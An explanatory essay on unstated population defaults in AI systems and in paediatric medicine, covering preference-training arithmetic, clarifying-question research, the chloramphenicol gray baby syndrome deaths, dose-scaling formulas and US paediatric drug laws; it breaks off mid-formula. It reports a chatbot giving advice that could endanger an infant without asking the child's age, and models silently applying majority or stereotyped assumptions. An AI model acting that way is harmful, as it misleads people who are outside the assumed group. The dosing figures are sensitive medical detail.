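# Silent Population Defaults in AI, and the Record of Treating Children as Small Adults

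## How a system comes to treat everyone as the majority

A silent population default is an answer or setting that fits one population but that a system applies to everyone, without stating that assumption or asking whether it holds. *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (Draelos, Afreen and colleagues, 2025) reports an example from GPT-4o, an OpenAI chatbot model. When asked how to get mucus out of a child's throat, the model listed water, soup and herbal tea alongside breast milk and formula. This is ordinary advice for a six-year-old, but plain water can be fatal to a two-month-old baby, and the reply did not ask the child's age or mention that it mattered.

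The reference population of a default is the group whose data or needs set it, which here means children past infancy. An underrepresented group has too little weight in the data, tests or design to affect the default, as infants seem to here. Medicine had the same problem long before chatbots existed, when doctors scaled children's doses from those of older patients. It has since responded with laws, labels and dosing rules.

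A silent default can fail a group that nobody thinks ill of, which distinguishes it from open prejudice. The engineers behind a chatbot presumably wish babies well. A default also differs from random error because it errs in the same direction for the same people every time. A shaky kitchen scale reads a little high one day and a little low the next, so averaging repeated weighings brings the result closer to the truth. An announced default differs from a silent one, even when the evidence behind it is just as narrow. A label reading "for adults and children over 12" lets a baby's parent see that the dose is for somebody else.

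Silent defaults do most of their damage when a question is underspecified, meaning that the right answer depends on a fact about the person that the question leaves out. Such questions are common. *Contextualized Evaluations* (Malaviya, Chang and colleagues, 2024) sampled 3,580 queries from five datasets that researchers use to test language models, the text-predicting programs behind chatbots. Three leading models all classified 1,881 of the queries, a little over half, as needing more context. One example is "Is coffee good for you?" A reply about antioxidants and alertness suits most people but could mislead someone with high blood pressure. Another query is about how long a child will take to speak with therapy, and anyone answering it would want to know the child's age.

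Malaviya and colleagues also had a model rate how well GPT-4o's replies, written without any such context, suited different kinds of users. The model rated the replies as better suited to Western, better-off, young and middle-aged adults. This result is only suggestive, because human raters partly disagreed with the model (the rank correlation was 0.65 for age and 0.28 for income).

### The arithmetic of a missing group

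Let x stand for what a system can see about a case, y for the right answer and g for the person's group. If the system does not observe g, the best it can learn from its data is

p(y | x) = Σ_g p(g | x) · p(y | x, g)

The overall probability of an answer is the chance that the person belongs to a given group, multiplied by the probability of the answer within that group, and added up over all groups. This mixture correctly describes the whole population, but harm arises when a designer turns it into one reply for one person.

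Suppose a file lists 100 patients with the same illness but doesn't record their ages. Ninety are adults who need 500 mg of a drug, and ten are children who need 150 mg. The single dose a that minimises the total squared error, 90(a − 500)² + 10(a − 150)², is the average, (90 × 500 + 10 × 150) / 100 = 465 mg. An adult on that dose gets 7% too little, and a child gets about three times the right amount.

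A designer who chooses the most common answer gets 500 mg, which is right for every adult but more than three times what a child needs. Because 90% of the patients are adults, this answer is right 90% of the time, which looks good as a single score. A system that draws its answers at random from p(y | x), as chatbots roughly do, would give a child the correct dose one time in ten and an adult the child's dose just as often.

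Even with ten million patients in the same proportions, the results would still be 465 mg and 500 mg. With fifty adults and fifty children, the average falls to 325 mg, which is too little for every adult and more than double what a child needs. Recording age and using it does help, because the system can then work from p(y | x, g), which in this file is a single correct dose for each group.

Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, call this aggregation bias, which occurs when one model is used for groups in which the same inputs have different right answers. The model may suit no group, like the 465 mg dose, or the dominant group, like the 500 mg dose. Their medical example is HbA1c, a blood measure used to diagnose and monitor diabetes. HbA1c levels differ in complex ways by ethnicity and sex, so a single model of diabetic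 complications is unlikely to be the best one for any group, even if the data include equal numbers from each.

They distinguish aggregation bias from representation bias, in which a group supplies too few examples for the model to learn its pattern well. Even a perfectly representative sample can have this flaw, because a group that makes up 5% of the population will make up only 5% of the data. The dose file contains ten examples of the children's answer and lacks only the label. If those ten children were removed, a model would have only the adult pattern to apply to children. This is misgeneralization, which means applying a pattern learned from one population to another where it does not hold.

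In practice, a prompt usually contains some clue about whom the question concerns. If a parent mentions a cot, for example, the question is much more likely to be about an infant. Language models pick up such cues, but this does not always improve their answers. *Reading Between the Prompts* (Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández, 2025) found that models infer a user's demographic group from stereotypical signals in a conversation, and that for a number of groups the inference persists even after the user states a different identity. A system can therefore replace an answer suited to the majority with one based on a stereotype, without disclosing either assumption to the user.

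### Preference training and hidden context

In a later stage of chatbot training, votes can have the same effect as the doses described above. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of replies and pick the better one. Developers fit a scoring function, the reward model, to these choices and train the chatbot to produce replies that score well. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, study the effects of hidden context, which is information that affects raters' choices but that the reward model never receives. The rater's identity is usually hidden context, because developers pool the comparisons anonymously.

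In their hypothetical example, a company trains an assistant for college applicants on feedback from its own customers, who mostly come from well-off families. Most customers would rather see other content than information about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so the assistant learns to leave it out. This benefits the majority slightly, but poorer students lose information they needed to work out how to afford college.

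Suppose 80 of every 100 students are well off, and a paragraph about the grant makes a reply 1 point less useful to them but 30 points more useful to the other 20. The paragraph adds an average of (20 × 30 − 80 × 1) / 100 = 5.2 points, so a developer who cared about average benefit would keep it. But head-to-head comparisons record only which reply each student chose, not how much the choice mattered, so the reply without the paragraph wins 80 times in 100.

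Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that, with unlimited data and randomly chosen pairs, the standard method ranks replies by their Borda count, a score from voting theory that here equals the average probability that a reply beats the alternatives. If the students had rated usefulness numerically, ordinary least-squares regression would have recovered the average and kept the paragraph. They also prove that any algorithm using only comparisons, however many it is given, will get the average preferences of some population wrong.

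Ranking replies by comparisons still generally matches ranking them by average benefit if hidden differences between raters add the same sort of noise to every reply. The rankings diverge when group membership changes the value of particular replies. A line about infants in a health answer is plausibly such a case, because it is a slight nuisance to most raters but is what matters to a few. Siththaranjan and colleagues also caution that a method that gave full weight to intense preferences could end up serving whoever holds the most extreme ones. The evidence so far consists of proofs and small experiments. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), a review, lists the smoothing away of rare but important preferences among the failures to expect from RLHF, but it bases this on voting theory, not on an audit of any chatbot.

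Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure how much users can lose with a ratio called distortion. It is the average benefit from the best single way of answering everyone, divided by the average benefit from the one preference training produces. A ratio of 1 means no loss. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, point out that a guarantee on this ratio for the whole population does not extend to subgroups.

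In a simple example, two kinds of user are equally common, and each values only one of two replies. Any fixed mix of the replies provides half the possible benefit, while a system that can tell which kind of user it faces provides all of it. In an experiment with people's ratings of four coffees, a method that lets the answer depend on group lowered the average distortion for the worst-served group to 1.08, compared with 1.28 for a method that did not use group membership. However, the system must observe group membership both in training and in use. That information may be available from stored account settings, but it is often missing when a worried parent types a single line.

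Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* that when one policy has to serve everybody, the best target is the average reward across types of user. Developers need some information about their raters to find that target, though even a little helps.

### Missing knowledge and missing selection

An AI system can give a wrong answer for an underrepresented group for two reasons. In a knowledge failure, the system does not have the right answer for the group, so naming the group does not help. In a selection failure, it has the right answer but gives the majority's unless someone names the group. Fixing a knowledge failure requires new data, and in medicine perhaps new trials, while fixing a selection failure may only require asking the user which group the question concerns.

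The clearest evidence that selection failures exist comes from work on culture. In *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*, Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o in Japanese what colour a pumpkin is and got "orange". When they asked about pumpkins in Japan, they got "green", which is correct there. They then tested seven models on questions with a local and an American answer, in English, Turkish, Russian, French and Bengali. Models usually did more than 10 percentage points better when the question came with a line such as "I live in [country]", and in one case 68 points better.

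The version that named the country was in English and the version that did not was in the local language, so part of the gap in those figures may come from the models' weak Turkish or Bengali. *The Masked Advantage* (2026) separates the two effects across 13 locales and roughly 80 models, and finds that poor results in a local language often come from weak proficiency that masks cultural knowledge the model does have. Veselovsky and colleagues provide cleaner evidence. When they put a single local word before the question, such as the name of a dish or a currency, the gap shrank dramatically. Such a word changes which answer the model gives without adding any information about names or cities.

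Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues (2026), in *Location Not Found*, draw the same distinction between what a model can answer and what it answers by default, but their results show that the two are not fully separate. Some errors remained even when the question named the country. Among the stronger models, the more accurate ones gave the American answer in a larger share of their remaining errors. They take this as a sign that the American answer overrides local facts instead of filling gaps in knowledge. This reading is reasonable, though ignorance on the hardest questions could produce some of the same pattern.

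Exam results suggest that language models contain much of the basic knowledge of children's medicine. *Can Large Language Models Function as Qualified Pediatricians?* (2025) reports that the Chinese model Qwen3-235B-A22B answered over 90% of licensing-level questions correctly, but that its performance fell by 15% as tasks grew more complex. Exams are a poor guide to selection, however. Draelos and colleagues observe that exam questions supply all the necessary information, whereas patients' questions are short and leave out clinical context. A model could therefore score highly and still give the reply about mucus. That reply alone is consistent with both explanations, and someone would have to ask again with the age included to distinguish them.

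### When a default is reasonable

Every answer rests on some assumptions, and a chatbot that checked them all would be tedious to use. Let p be the probability that the person belongs to a group that needs a different answer, h the harm if that person gets the majority's answer, and c the inconvenience of being asked. Answering straight away carries an expected harm of p × h, while asking imposes c on everyone, including the majority for whom the default was fine. So the system should ask when p × h is greater than c.

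In the dose example, p is 0.1. Suppose a tripled dose does 1,000 times as much harm as the bother of answering one question. Then p × h is 100 and c is 1, so the system should clearly ask. Asking would remain worthwhile until children made up fewer than one patient in a thousand. With a pancake recipe, the harm might be only twice the bother, and the same 10% chance would not justify a question. Confidence alone is therefore a bad guide. A system that is 99% sure it is dealing with an adult should still ask about the drug (0.01 × 1,000 = 10) but give the pancake recipe without asking.

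*Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) traces this long-standing reasoning to the design principles of the computer scientist Eric Horvitz, and *Act or Clarify?* (2026) frames the same choice in terms of expected regret. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) turned the reasoning into a procedure that a language model can run during a conversation. For each candidate question, the procedure estimates the value of the best action after each possible reply, averages over the replies, and subtracts both the value of the best action available now and a penalty for asking. It asks the question with the highest result and stops when no result is positive.

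The tests included a guessing game in which correctly guessing an animal earned 1 point and a correct medical diagnosis earned 10. Across four kinds of task, the procedure matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. In the guessing game with a small penalty per question, it scored 14.14, while a well-tuned rule that asked whenever confidence was low scored 11.49.

The rule makes two assumptions that matter for underrepresented groups. The first is that the person's reply will change the answer. Under a knowledge failure it may not, and then asking about age is worth little unless the system can at least refer the parent to a doctor. The second is that p is roughly right. Dong and colleagues get their probabilities by prompting the language model itself, so a model with a strong default towards adults could put p for children near zero, compute that a question is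 worthless, and answer as before. For these groups, it would be better to take p from outside the system, for instance from records of who uses it.

Training can make a chatbot more or less likely to ask clarifying questions. With rare exceptions, the chatbots that Draelos and colleagues tested answered without asking one first. *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (2024) proposes a labelling scheme in which a rater answers the chatbot's question, sees the final reply, and gives the question credit if that reply fits what the rater meant. Ties go to the direct answer, to discourage needless questions. This scheme recovers some of what ordinary comparisons lose, but only for meanings the raters have in mind, so a question about age gets no credit if no rater is thinking of a baby.

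A system can also state its assumption instead of asking, for example by writing "for a child over one year old". This adds only half a line, needs no reply, and lets the reader see whom the answer applies to.

### Four questions for every case

Any silent default, whether in a drug dose or a chatbot, raises the questions of whose data it came from and what hid the substitution. Answering the first identifies the reference population, and often a practical reason why that group was easy to study. An average score can hide the substitution, like the 90% in the dose file, and so can luck. The legal drinking age is 21 in both the United States and Indonesia, so a model that gives Indonesians the American figure appears to know Indonesian law.

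The default may come to light through an injury, a test that names the affected group, or a disaggregated evaluation, which reports results for each group separately. The cause also matters when choosing a remedy, since a larger dataset will not make a chatbot ask a parent how old the child is, and a chatbot that does ask still needs a dose that somebody has tested in children.

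## Chloramphenicol and newborn babies, 1956–1960

Chloramphenicol, an antibiotic, went into mass production in the United States in 1949. In the late 1950s American doctors gave it to premature babies at 100 milligrams per kilogram of body weight per day, the dose they already used for older infants and children. Newborns remove the drug from their blood much more slowly than older children do, so it built up, and babies across the country turned grey, collapsed and died.

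Much of the story comes from William Silverman, a paediatrician at Babies Hospital in New York, whose 1980 book *Retrolental Fibroplasia* is online at Neonatology on the Web. Silverman was a close witness, having helped run the seminar at which a colleague first proposed the treatment. He also spent much of his career campaigning for randomised trials, in which chance decides who gets which treatment, and he tells the story as an argument for them.

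### Routine antibiotics and the sulfisoxazole trial

Serious infections in very small babies begin with vague signs, and in the 1940s doctors often recognised them late or not at all. In 1947 doctors in Edinburgh tried to get round the problem by giving penicillin to every baby under 1.6 kg for the first week of life. They reported better survival, and doctors in Malmö, Sweden, reported much the same in 1949. Few European hospitals adopted the routine, according to Silverman's account on Neonatology on the Web, but American nurseries took it up quickly.

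From 1953, Babies Hospital used penicillin with sulfisoxazole, a new antibacterial drug in the sulfonamide family that needed only one or two injections a day. For a year and a half the staff saw no sign of trouble. Many of the smallest babies died in those years, but relatively few died of infection, so the treatment seemed to be working.

In 1954 the results of a national trial implicated the liberal use of oxygen, another routine in these nurseries, in an epidemic of blindness among premature babies. Silverman and his colleagues began to doubt their other routines and decided to compare their standard drugs with a proposed replacement, oxytetracycline. They built the comparison into a trial of humidity levels in incubators. Silverman (2003) recalled that they had thought of it as a mundane exercise, in *Personal reflections on lessons learned from randomized trials involving newborn infants*.

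*A Difference in Mortality Rate and Incidence of Kernicterus Among Premature Infants* (Silverman, 1956) reported results for 193 babies of low birth weight. In the first 120 hours, 20.6% of the babies on oxytetracycline died, compared with 48.4% of those on the standard treatment, penicillin and sulfisoxazole. By 28 days the figures were 27.8% and 63.2%, or about one extra death for every three babies on the standard treatment.

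Infection did not explain the gap, since blood cultures taken after death were positive less often in the sulfisoxazole group. Pathologists instead found kernicterus, which is brain damage from bilirubin, the yellow pigment behind jaundice. Among autopsied babies who had died within 28 days, 43.2% of the sulfisoxazole group had kernicterus, compared with 4.5% of the oxytetracycline group. Doctors had been tracking infection, which the standard drugs controlled well, and had overlooked the deaths from kernicterus.

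Researchers worked out the mechanism in 1959. Bilirubin in the blood normally stays attached to a protein called albumin. Sulfisoxazole detaches it, and the loose bilirubin can enter the brain. *Learning Lessons from Adverse Drug Reactions in Children* (Sammons and Choonara, 2016) notes that a drug's attachment to blood proteins seldom matters, except in sick premature babies, who often have high bilirubin and for whom it matters a great deal. Experience with older patients would therefore have given little warning.

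Both groups in this trial received antibacterial drugs, so the death rates alone could not show whether sulfisoxazole was worse than no treatment. The autopsies and the mechanism discovered later make the case against it much stronger. The team had pledged not to look at any results until the last baby had enrolled, so that they would not stop when the results happened to favour one treatment. Silverman realised afterwards that an earlier look would have ended the trial sooner. For later trials, the team adopted a method that allows continuous checks under rules fixed in advance, which the statistician Abraham Wald had devised for testing batches of torpedoes.

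### A proposal for a trial

In 1956 Ethel Dunham, who was revising her textbook on premature infants, asked Hattie Alexander of Columbia University, a leading authority on infectious disease, about antibacterial treatment. Penicillin was bringing some infections under control, but coliform infections were becoming prominent in newborns and responded poorly to treatment. With the kernicterus deaths in mind, Alexander advised caution with any new step and proposed a controlled trial in the babies at highest risk.

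She repeated the idea in a short talk at the Biltmore Hotel in Manhattan on 7 October 1956. She said a combination of chloramphenicol, erythromycin and sulfadiazine would be "worthy of trial" in all infants who weighed less than 2,000 grams at birth. Her dose of chloramphenicol was 100 mg/kg/day. Sulfadiazine is a sulfonamide, like sulfisoxazole, and nobody yet knew how sulfisoxazole had caused harm.

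According to Neonatology on the Web, Alexander never made the proposal in public again, and the report of the seminar took nine months to appear in print. Doctors in every state still began using the combination, or variations that included chloramphenicol, without any comparison group. Silverman blames deference to experts and the way doctors copy one another. He cites a 1957 study by Coleman and co-workers that tracked 125 physicians in four cities after another new antibiotic came on the market. The number of new users each month grew in proportion to the number who had already started, and early on doctors followed colleagues and then friends. The study did not cover premature nurseries, but the same process would explain how the proposal spread across the country from a talk in a hotel parlour.

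It would also explain how the warning disappeared. Alexander had said openly that the regimen needed testing. The doctors who adopted it used the drugs without running the trial, so an announced assumption became a silent population default. The reference population was older infants and children, for whom a dose was available because doctors had already been using it. There was no newborn dose. Sammons and Choonara point out that nobody had studied how newborns metabolise drugs when doctors first gave them chloramphenicol.

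This was a knowledge failure. Alexander named the group precisely, down to a weight limit, and the group still got the older children's dose.

### Deaths during an influenza epidemic

Nurses and doctors began to see a disorder they did not recognise. On the third or fourth day of life, a baby's abdomen swelled, and the baby vomited, breathed irregularly and became pale. Then the circulation failed, the skin turned ashen grey, and the baby died within hours. Staff called it the "gray syndrome", and it is now usually known as gray baby syndrome.

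Several severe influenza epidemics struck the United States in the same years, and many babies in the nurseries died of pneumonia. Silverman gives this as the reason doctors took so long to connect the new deaths with the drug. The choice of patients probably added to the delay, because doctors gave chloramphenicol to babies they already expected to catch dangerous infections, and a sudden collapse could easily look like an infection the antibiotic had failed to stop. A nursery that treated all its small babies also had no untreated ones to compare them with.

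In 1959 J. M. Sutherland reported the deaths of three newborns in Cincinnati who had received large amounts of chloramphenicol. *Studying the Evolving Knowledge of Adverse Drug Reactions* (Star and Choonara, 2019) uses this report as an early example of how a few case descriptions can identify a harm. But three deaths are not enough to calculate a rate, because nobody knows how many babies took the drug and survived, or how many would have died without it.

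A controlled trial in Los Angeles provided that comparison. L. E. Burns, J. E. Hodgman and A. B. Cass published it on 24 December 1959 as *Fatal Circulatory Collapse in Premature Infants Receiving Chloramphenicol*. Babies who received chloramphenicol died at a substantially higher rate than untreated babies in the trial. Because the two groups were studied over the same period, influenza threatened both and could not easily account for the difference. The comparison with untreated babies also showed whether babies would have been better off with no drug, a question the sulfisoxazole trial had left open.

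Critics in the US Senate attacked the trial itself for assigning babies to treatment by lot, as Silverman recounts on Neonatology on the Web. He contrasts their objection with doctors' freedom to prescribe an untested treatment to every patient. A doctor named Smithells had similarly complained that he needed permission to give a new drug to half his patients but not to all of them.

### Why the drug built up

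Four months after the Los Angeles trial, Weiss, Glazko and Weston (1960) published a physiological explanation in *Chloramphenicol in the newborn infant*. The subtitle refers to the drug's toxicity in "excessive doses", but 100 mg/kg/day was an ordinary dose for an older child and was excessive for newborns because of how their livers work.

The liver inactivates chloramphenicol by glucuronidation, which turns it into a harmless, water-soluble product that the kidneys can excrete. Newborns have little of the enzyme that carries out this reaction. In *Potentially Hazardous Drugs in the Paediatric ICU*, Beckers, Verbruggen and colleagues (2026) attribute about 85% of the drug's clearance to the liver and add that newborns' kidneys are also slow to excrete it.

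Clearance is the volume of blood that the body frees of a drug in a given time, for example in litres per hour. Under steady dosing it determines the average concentration:

concentration = rate of dosing / clearance

If a patient receives 100 mg of a drug an hour and clears 5 litres an hour, the level settles at 20 mg per litre. If clearance is only 2 litres an hour, the same dose gives 50 mg per litre. Beckers and colleagues recommend keeping chloramphenicol between 15 and 25 mg per litre and associate levels above 50 with gray baby syndrome, which can be fatal. A baby who clears the drug at 40% of the expected rate can therefore reach 50 mg per litre instead of 20, even if the arithmetic behind the dose is correct.

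### Three ways to scale a dose

To keep the concentration the same in a smaller patient, a doctor has to reduce the dose in line with clearance. The hard part is predicting clearance in somebody nobody has measured. The simplest method assumes that it is proportional to weight. If W is weight in kilograms and CLstd is the clearance of a standard 70 kg adult, then

CL = CLstd × (W/70)

Any fixed dose in milligrams per kilogram treats a child as literally a small adult, because it assumes that each kilogram of the child's body processes as much of the drug as each kilogram of an adult's.

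Small bodies do more work per kilogram than large ones, however. Across mammals, metabolic rate rises roughly with weight to the power of 0.75, and pharmacologists have borrowed the pattern for drugs. They call this allometric scaling:

CL = CLstd × (W/70)^0.75

Under this rule, an animal half the weight of another has about 59% of the other's clearance, rather than 50%. *Scaling clearance in paediatric pharmacokinetics* (Germovsek, Barker and colleagues, 2016) traces the idea to the 1950s, when paediatricians recognised that clearance follows body surface area more closely than weight. Children therefore need more milligrams per kilogram than adults.

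Neither formula takes account of the fact that a newborn's liver and kidneys are still developing. A third method multiplies the allometric result by a maturation function, which is the fraction of mature function that the organ has reached:

CL = CLstd × (W/70)^0.75 × PMA^Hill / (TM50^Hill + PMA^Hill)

Postmenstrual age (PMA) is the length of the pregnancy plus the baby's age since birth, in weeks. TM50 is the PMA at which the organ reaches half of its mature function. The Hill coefficient sets how steeply function rises around that age. *Advancing Pediatric Dose Scaling* (Kudgus Lokken, Illamola and colleagues, 2026) gives a TM50 of 47.7 weeks and a Hill coefficient of about 3.4 for filtration by the kidneys.

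For a 3 kg baby born at 40 weeks, linear scaling gives 3/70, or 4.3%, of adult clearance. Raising 3/70 to the power of 0.75 gives 9.4%. The maturation function at 40 weeks is 40^3.4 / (47.7^3.4 + 40^3.4), or about 0.35. Multiplying 9.4% by this gives 3.3%. The same steps give the following results for a premature baby and a two-year-old.

| Patient | Linear in weight | Weight to the power of 0.75 | With maturation |
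|---|---|---|---|
| Premature baby, 1.5 kg, 32 weeks | 2.1% | 5.6% | 1.1% |
| Term newborn, 3 kg, 40 weeks | 4.3% | 9.4% | 3.3% |
| Two-year-old, 12 kg | 17% | 27% | 26% |

If the last column is right, linear scaling gives a term newborn about 28% too much of a drug cleared by kidney filtration and a two-year-old about a third too little. Allometric scaling without an adjustment for maturation corrects the two-year-old's dose but raises the newborn's to nearly three times the right amount.

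The choice of reference population also matters. The chloramphenicol dose came from older infants and children, and in this model a two-year-old clears more of the drug per kilogram than an adult or a newborn. A term newborn clears about half as much per kilogram as the two-year-old, and the premature baby about a third. A dose per kilogram that suited toddlers would therefore produce roughly twice the intended concentration in a term newborn and nearly three times in the premature baby. Doctors would have come closer by scaling down from adults, even though children seem the more natural comparison.

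Measurements support including a maturation term, with some qualifications. Kudgus Lokken and colleagues compare predicted and measured filtration, both adjusted for body surface area. Scaling by size alone gives a newborn 105 to 110 millilitres per minute per 1.73 square metres, but the measured value is about 20 at birth and about 40 a week later. Multiplying the prediction by 0.35 gives roughly 38, which fits the end of the first week much better than the first day. Postmenstrual age counts weeks before and after birth equally, but Kudgus Lokken and colleagues advise treating the two separately in newborns. They also warn that prematurity and illness can disturb the curve, so the premature baby's 1.1% is only a rough guide.

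Researchers disagree about when kidney filtration reaches adult values. Beckers and colleagues say by three to five months of age, while Kudgus Lokken and colleagues, adjusting for body surface area, say one to two years. The maturation function above gives about 65% of the adult value at four months.

### A correction with its own default

None of these kidney figures gives a dose for chloramphenicol, because the liver clears most of the drug. Liver enzymes mature at different rates, and Kudgus Lokken and colleagues conclude that no single correction factor can cover all the drugs that the liver processes. Midazolam, a sedative that the liver clears almost entirely, shows how much the route of clearance can matter. Germovsek and colleagues fitted the same kind of equation to it and estimated a TM50 of 55.4 weeks and a Hill coefficient of 4.04. With those values, the 3 kg newborn has about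 2.0% of adult clearance, compared with 3.3% for kidney filtration. Chloramphenicol depends on a different enzyme from midazolam and would need its own curve.

Doctors in 1956 already adjusted the dose for weight, so at 100 mg/kg/day a 1.5 kg baby received an eighth of what a 12 kg toddler did. But this adjustment relied on the mistaken assumption that newborns clear as much of the drug per kilogram as older children do. Adjusting for weight probably also made the error harder to see, because a dose calculated from a baby's own weight seems tailored to that baby.

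More elaborate formulas can do the same thing. Allometric scaling assumes mature organs. A maturation function for kidney filtration assumes the drug leaves by filtration, and a curve drawn from healthy term babies assumes the patient resembles them. Sulfisoxazole shows a limit to the whole approach, because its danger came from its effect on bilirubin. Even if a formula had predicted clearance perfectly and kept the drug at the same concentration as in an older patient, that concentration could still have killed a jaundiced newborn.

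### The dispute over the 0.75 exponent

Pharmacologists still disagree about the exponent. For over a century, researchers have studied how metabolic rate scales with weight, and they most often defend 0.75 or 0.67, which approximates scaling by body surface area. Studies of human organs give a wider range. Germovsek and colleagues cite exponents of 0.63 for kidney filtration in children and adults and 0.78 for liver volume, which they link to blood flow through the liver.

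The exponent matters more the further a patient's weight is from 70 kg. Before any allowance for maturation, an exponent of 0.63 gives the 3 kg newborn 13.7% of adult clearance, and 0.78 gives 8.6%. For the 12 kg two-year-old, the figures are 33% and 25%.

In practice, the maturation function can offset much of the disagreement over the exponent. The kidney study behind the exponent of 0.63 (0.632 before rounding) paired it with a later TM50 of 55.4 weeks and a Hill coefficient of 3.33. Together these give the newborn 3.5% of adult clearance, close to the 3.3% from the standard exponent and its own curve. The estimates diverge if someone combines the exponent from one model with the maturation curve from the other. An exponent of 0.632 with a TM50 of 47.7 weeks gives 4.8%, which would raise the dose by nearly half.

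Germovsek and colleagues tested whether any rival beat the standard model, an exponent of 0.75 with a maturation function. They collected published clearance values for midazolam and for gentamicin, an antibiotic that leaves the body almost entirely through kidney filtration, and fitted 18 models to them. They scored each model with the Akaike information criterion, which rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters. No rival beat the standard model in every age group. Removing the maturation function made the gentamicin score 147 points worse overall and 111.5 points worse among newborns alone.

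They recommend the standard model for everyone, partly because a common formula makes studies easier to compare. However, their test was hard for a competing model to pass. Across all ages together, three of the midazolam models beat the standard by 9 to 11 points, even after the penalty for extra parameters. When the exponent was free to vary, the best value for midazolam was 0.57 and the TM50 moved from 55.4 to 68.3 weeks. The data therefore could not determine the exponent separately from the pace of maturation. The results are good grounds for using 0.75 as a convention, but weaker evidence that it is a biological constant.

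Other researchers have dropped the fixed exponent. Kudgus Lokken and colleagues describe an analysis of the antibiotics gentamicin, tobramycin and vancomycin in which an exponent that fell from about 1.4 in newborns to 1.0 in adults fitted better than a fixed exponent with a separate maturation term. They accept that the choice can substantially change predictions for young children, but write that exponents fitted to individual drugs rarely alter clinical decisions. For newborns, including maturation in the model makes a much bigger difference than choosing between exponents of 0.67 and 0.75.

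### The revised doses

Doctors had a reason to keep using chloramphenicol despite the deaths. *Safe and effective chloramphenicol dosages for premature infants*, a paper that followed the Los Angeles trial, reported that coliform bacteria were the main organisms in the infections it covered and that they were most consistently sensitive to this drug. The paper therefore looked for a dose that premature babies could tolerate.

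According to Star and Choonara, the findings of Weiss and colleagues suggested that newborns should get lower doses. The current American label halves the daily paediatric dose, given in four portions, for full-term babies up to two weeks old and for any child with immature metabolism. The dose now depends on age as well as weight, as in many later dosing rules.

The label also tells doctors to monitor the drug's level in the blood, and Beckers and colleagues advise measuring it every 48 hours. Unlike a formula for the average newborn, a blood test catches a baby whose liver works more slowly than the dosing schedule allows for. Beckers and colleagues would prefer that doctors avoid the drug in newborns where an alternative exists. British product information goes further for sulfonamides, ruling them out in premature babies and in the first six weeks of life, except against one type of pneumonia.

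Laws that require companies to study drugs in children came decades later. Doctors now rarely report gray baby syndrome, but according to the case report *Chloramphenicol-induced gray baby syndrome* it persists in some regions with few resources, where chloramphenicol may be one of the few antibiotics available. The syndrome can kill up to 40% of the babies who develop it.

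## Laws that pay for or require drug studies in children

In the 1960s Harry Shirkey, an American paediatrician, began calling children "therapeutic orphans" because doctors routinely gave them medicines that companies had tested only in adults. He thought the drug laws had made this worse, even though Congress had passed them partly because medicines had harmed children. In 1937 a liquid medicine made with a toxic solvent killed about a hundred Americans, many of them children, and the next year Congress required companies to show that a new drug was safe before selling it. Thalidomide, a sedative, later caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, mostly outside the United States, and in 1962 Congress also required companies to prove that a new drug works. Shirkey asked in 1972 whether anyone had intended these two laws to leave infants and children "singled out for neglect", according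 to the historian Cynthia Connolly's *Creating the "Therapeutic Orphan"*.

The 1962 law required proof only for the uses a company put on its label. A company could therefore test a drug in adults, win approval, and add a line saying that nobody had established its safety and effectiveness in children. This lost the company few sales, because American doctors may prescribe a drug off-label, meaning for patients or purposes the label does not cover. *Off-label psychopharmacologic prescribing for children* (Zito, Derivan and colleagues, 2008) puts off-label use at roughly 50–75% of all medication use in children.

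Doctors who read the disclaimer on the label could see the gap in evidence. But the disclaimer gave no dose for children, so doctors scaled down the adult dose or copied a colleague's. The parent received a prescription with the child's name on it and no sign that the evidence came from adults. An assumption disclosed on the label had become silent by the time the drug was dispensed. Similarly, the call for a trial of chloramphenicol had never reached the nurseries.

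Drug companies had reasons not to study their products in children. The U.S. *Senate Report 108-84* (2003) lists the small market, the difficulty of recruiting children and obtaining parents' consent, and the need to develop versions of a drug that younger patients can take. It also mentions lawsuits, because the time limit for suing can pause while the injured person is a child, so a company can be sued much later.

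### From labelling rules to a mandate

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) first tried to solve the problem through labels. A 1979 rule required labels to describe specific uses in children, "if any", so a company with none could keep the disclaimer. In 1994 the agency told companies to review their existing data and improve their labels where they could. They could rely partly on adult trials if the disease and the drug's effects were similar enough in children. Neither rule required new studies. Before 1997, according to the FDA, more than 80% of approved drugs had no labelling information specific to children.

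In 1997 Congress passed the Food and Drug Administration Modernization Act, which offered companies six extra months of protection from generic competition if they studied their drugs in children at the FDA's request. A year later the FDA issued the Pediatric Rule, which required studies in children of many new drugs and some already on sale. The Association of American Physicians and Surgeons and two other groups sued, and in October 2002 a federal court in Washington struck down the rule because Congress had not given the agency the power to issue it.

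In 2002, Congress passed the Best Pharmaceuticals for Children Act, which renewed the offer of exclusivity to companies that study their drugs in children and set up a research fund. In December 2003, the Pediatric Research Equity Act gave the Food and Drug Administration the power it had lacked to require pediatric studies. Congress made both laws permanent in 2012 and extended the requirement to many cancer drugs in 2017.

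### How the incentive works

Under BPCA, the FDA begins by sending a company a written request, which the company may refuse. In the request, the FDA sets a time frame and asks the company to propose wording for the label. One request can cover several uses of a drug, including uses not approved for adults, under the U.S. Code's *Pediatric studies of drugs*. Since 2012, the FDA has had to give a reason if a request leaves out newborns, under an amendment recorded in the U.S. Code.

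If the completed studies meet the terms of the request, the company gets its six months of exclusivity whatever the results, so it has one less reason to hide a finding that the drug doesn't work in children. The results go on the label either way.

The value of the reward depends on the drug's sales, which mostly means sales to adults. Let S be yearly sales, k the share that generic competitors would otherwise have taken, m the profit margin on those sales and C the cost of the studies. The company's net gain is then

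gain = ½ × S × k × m − C

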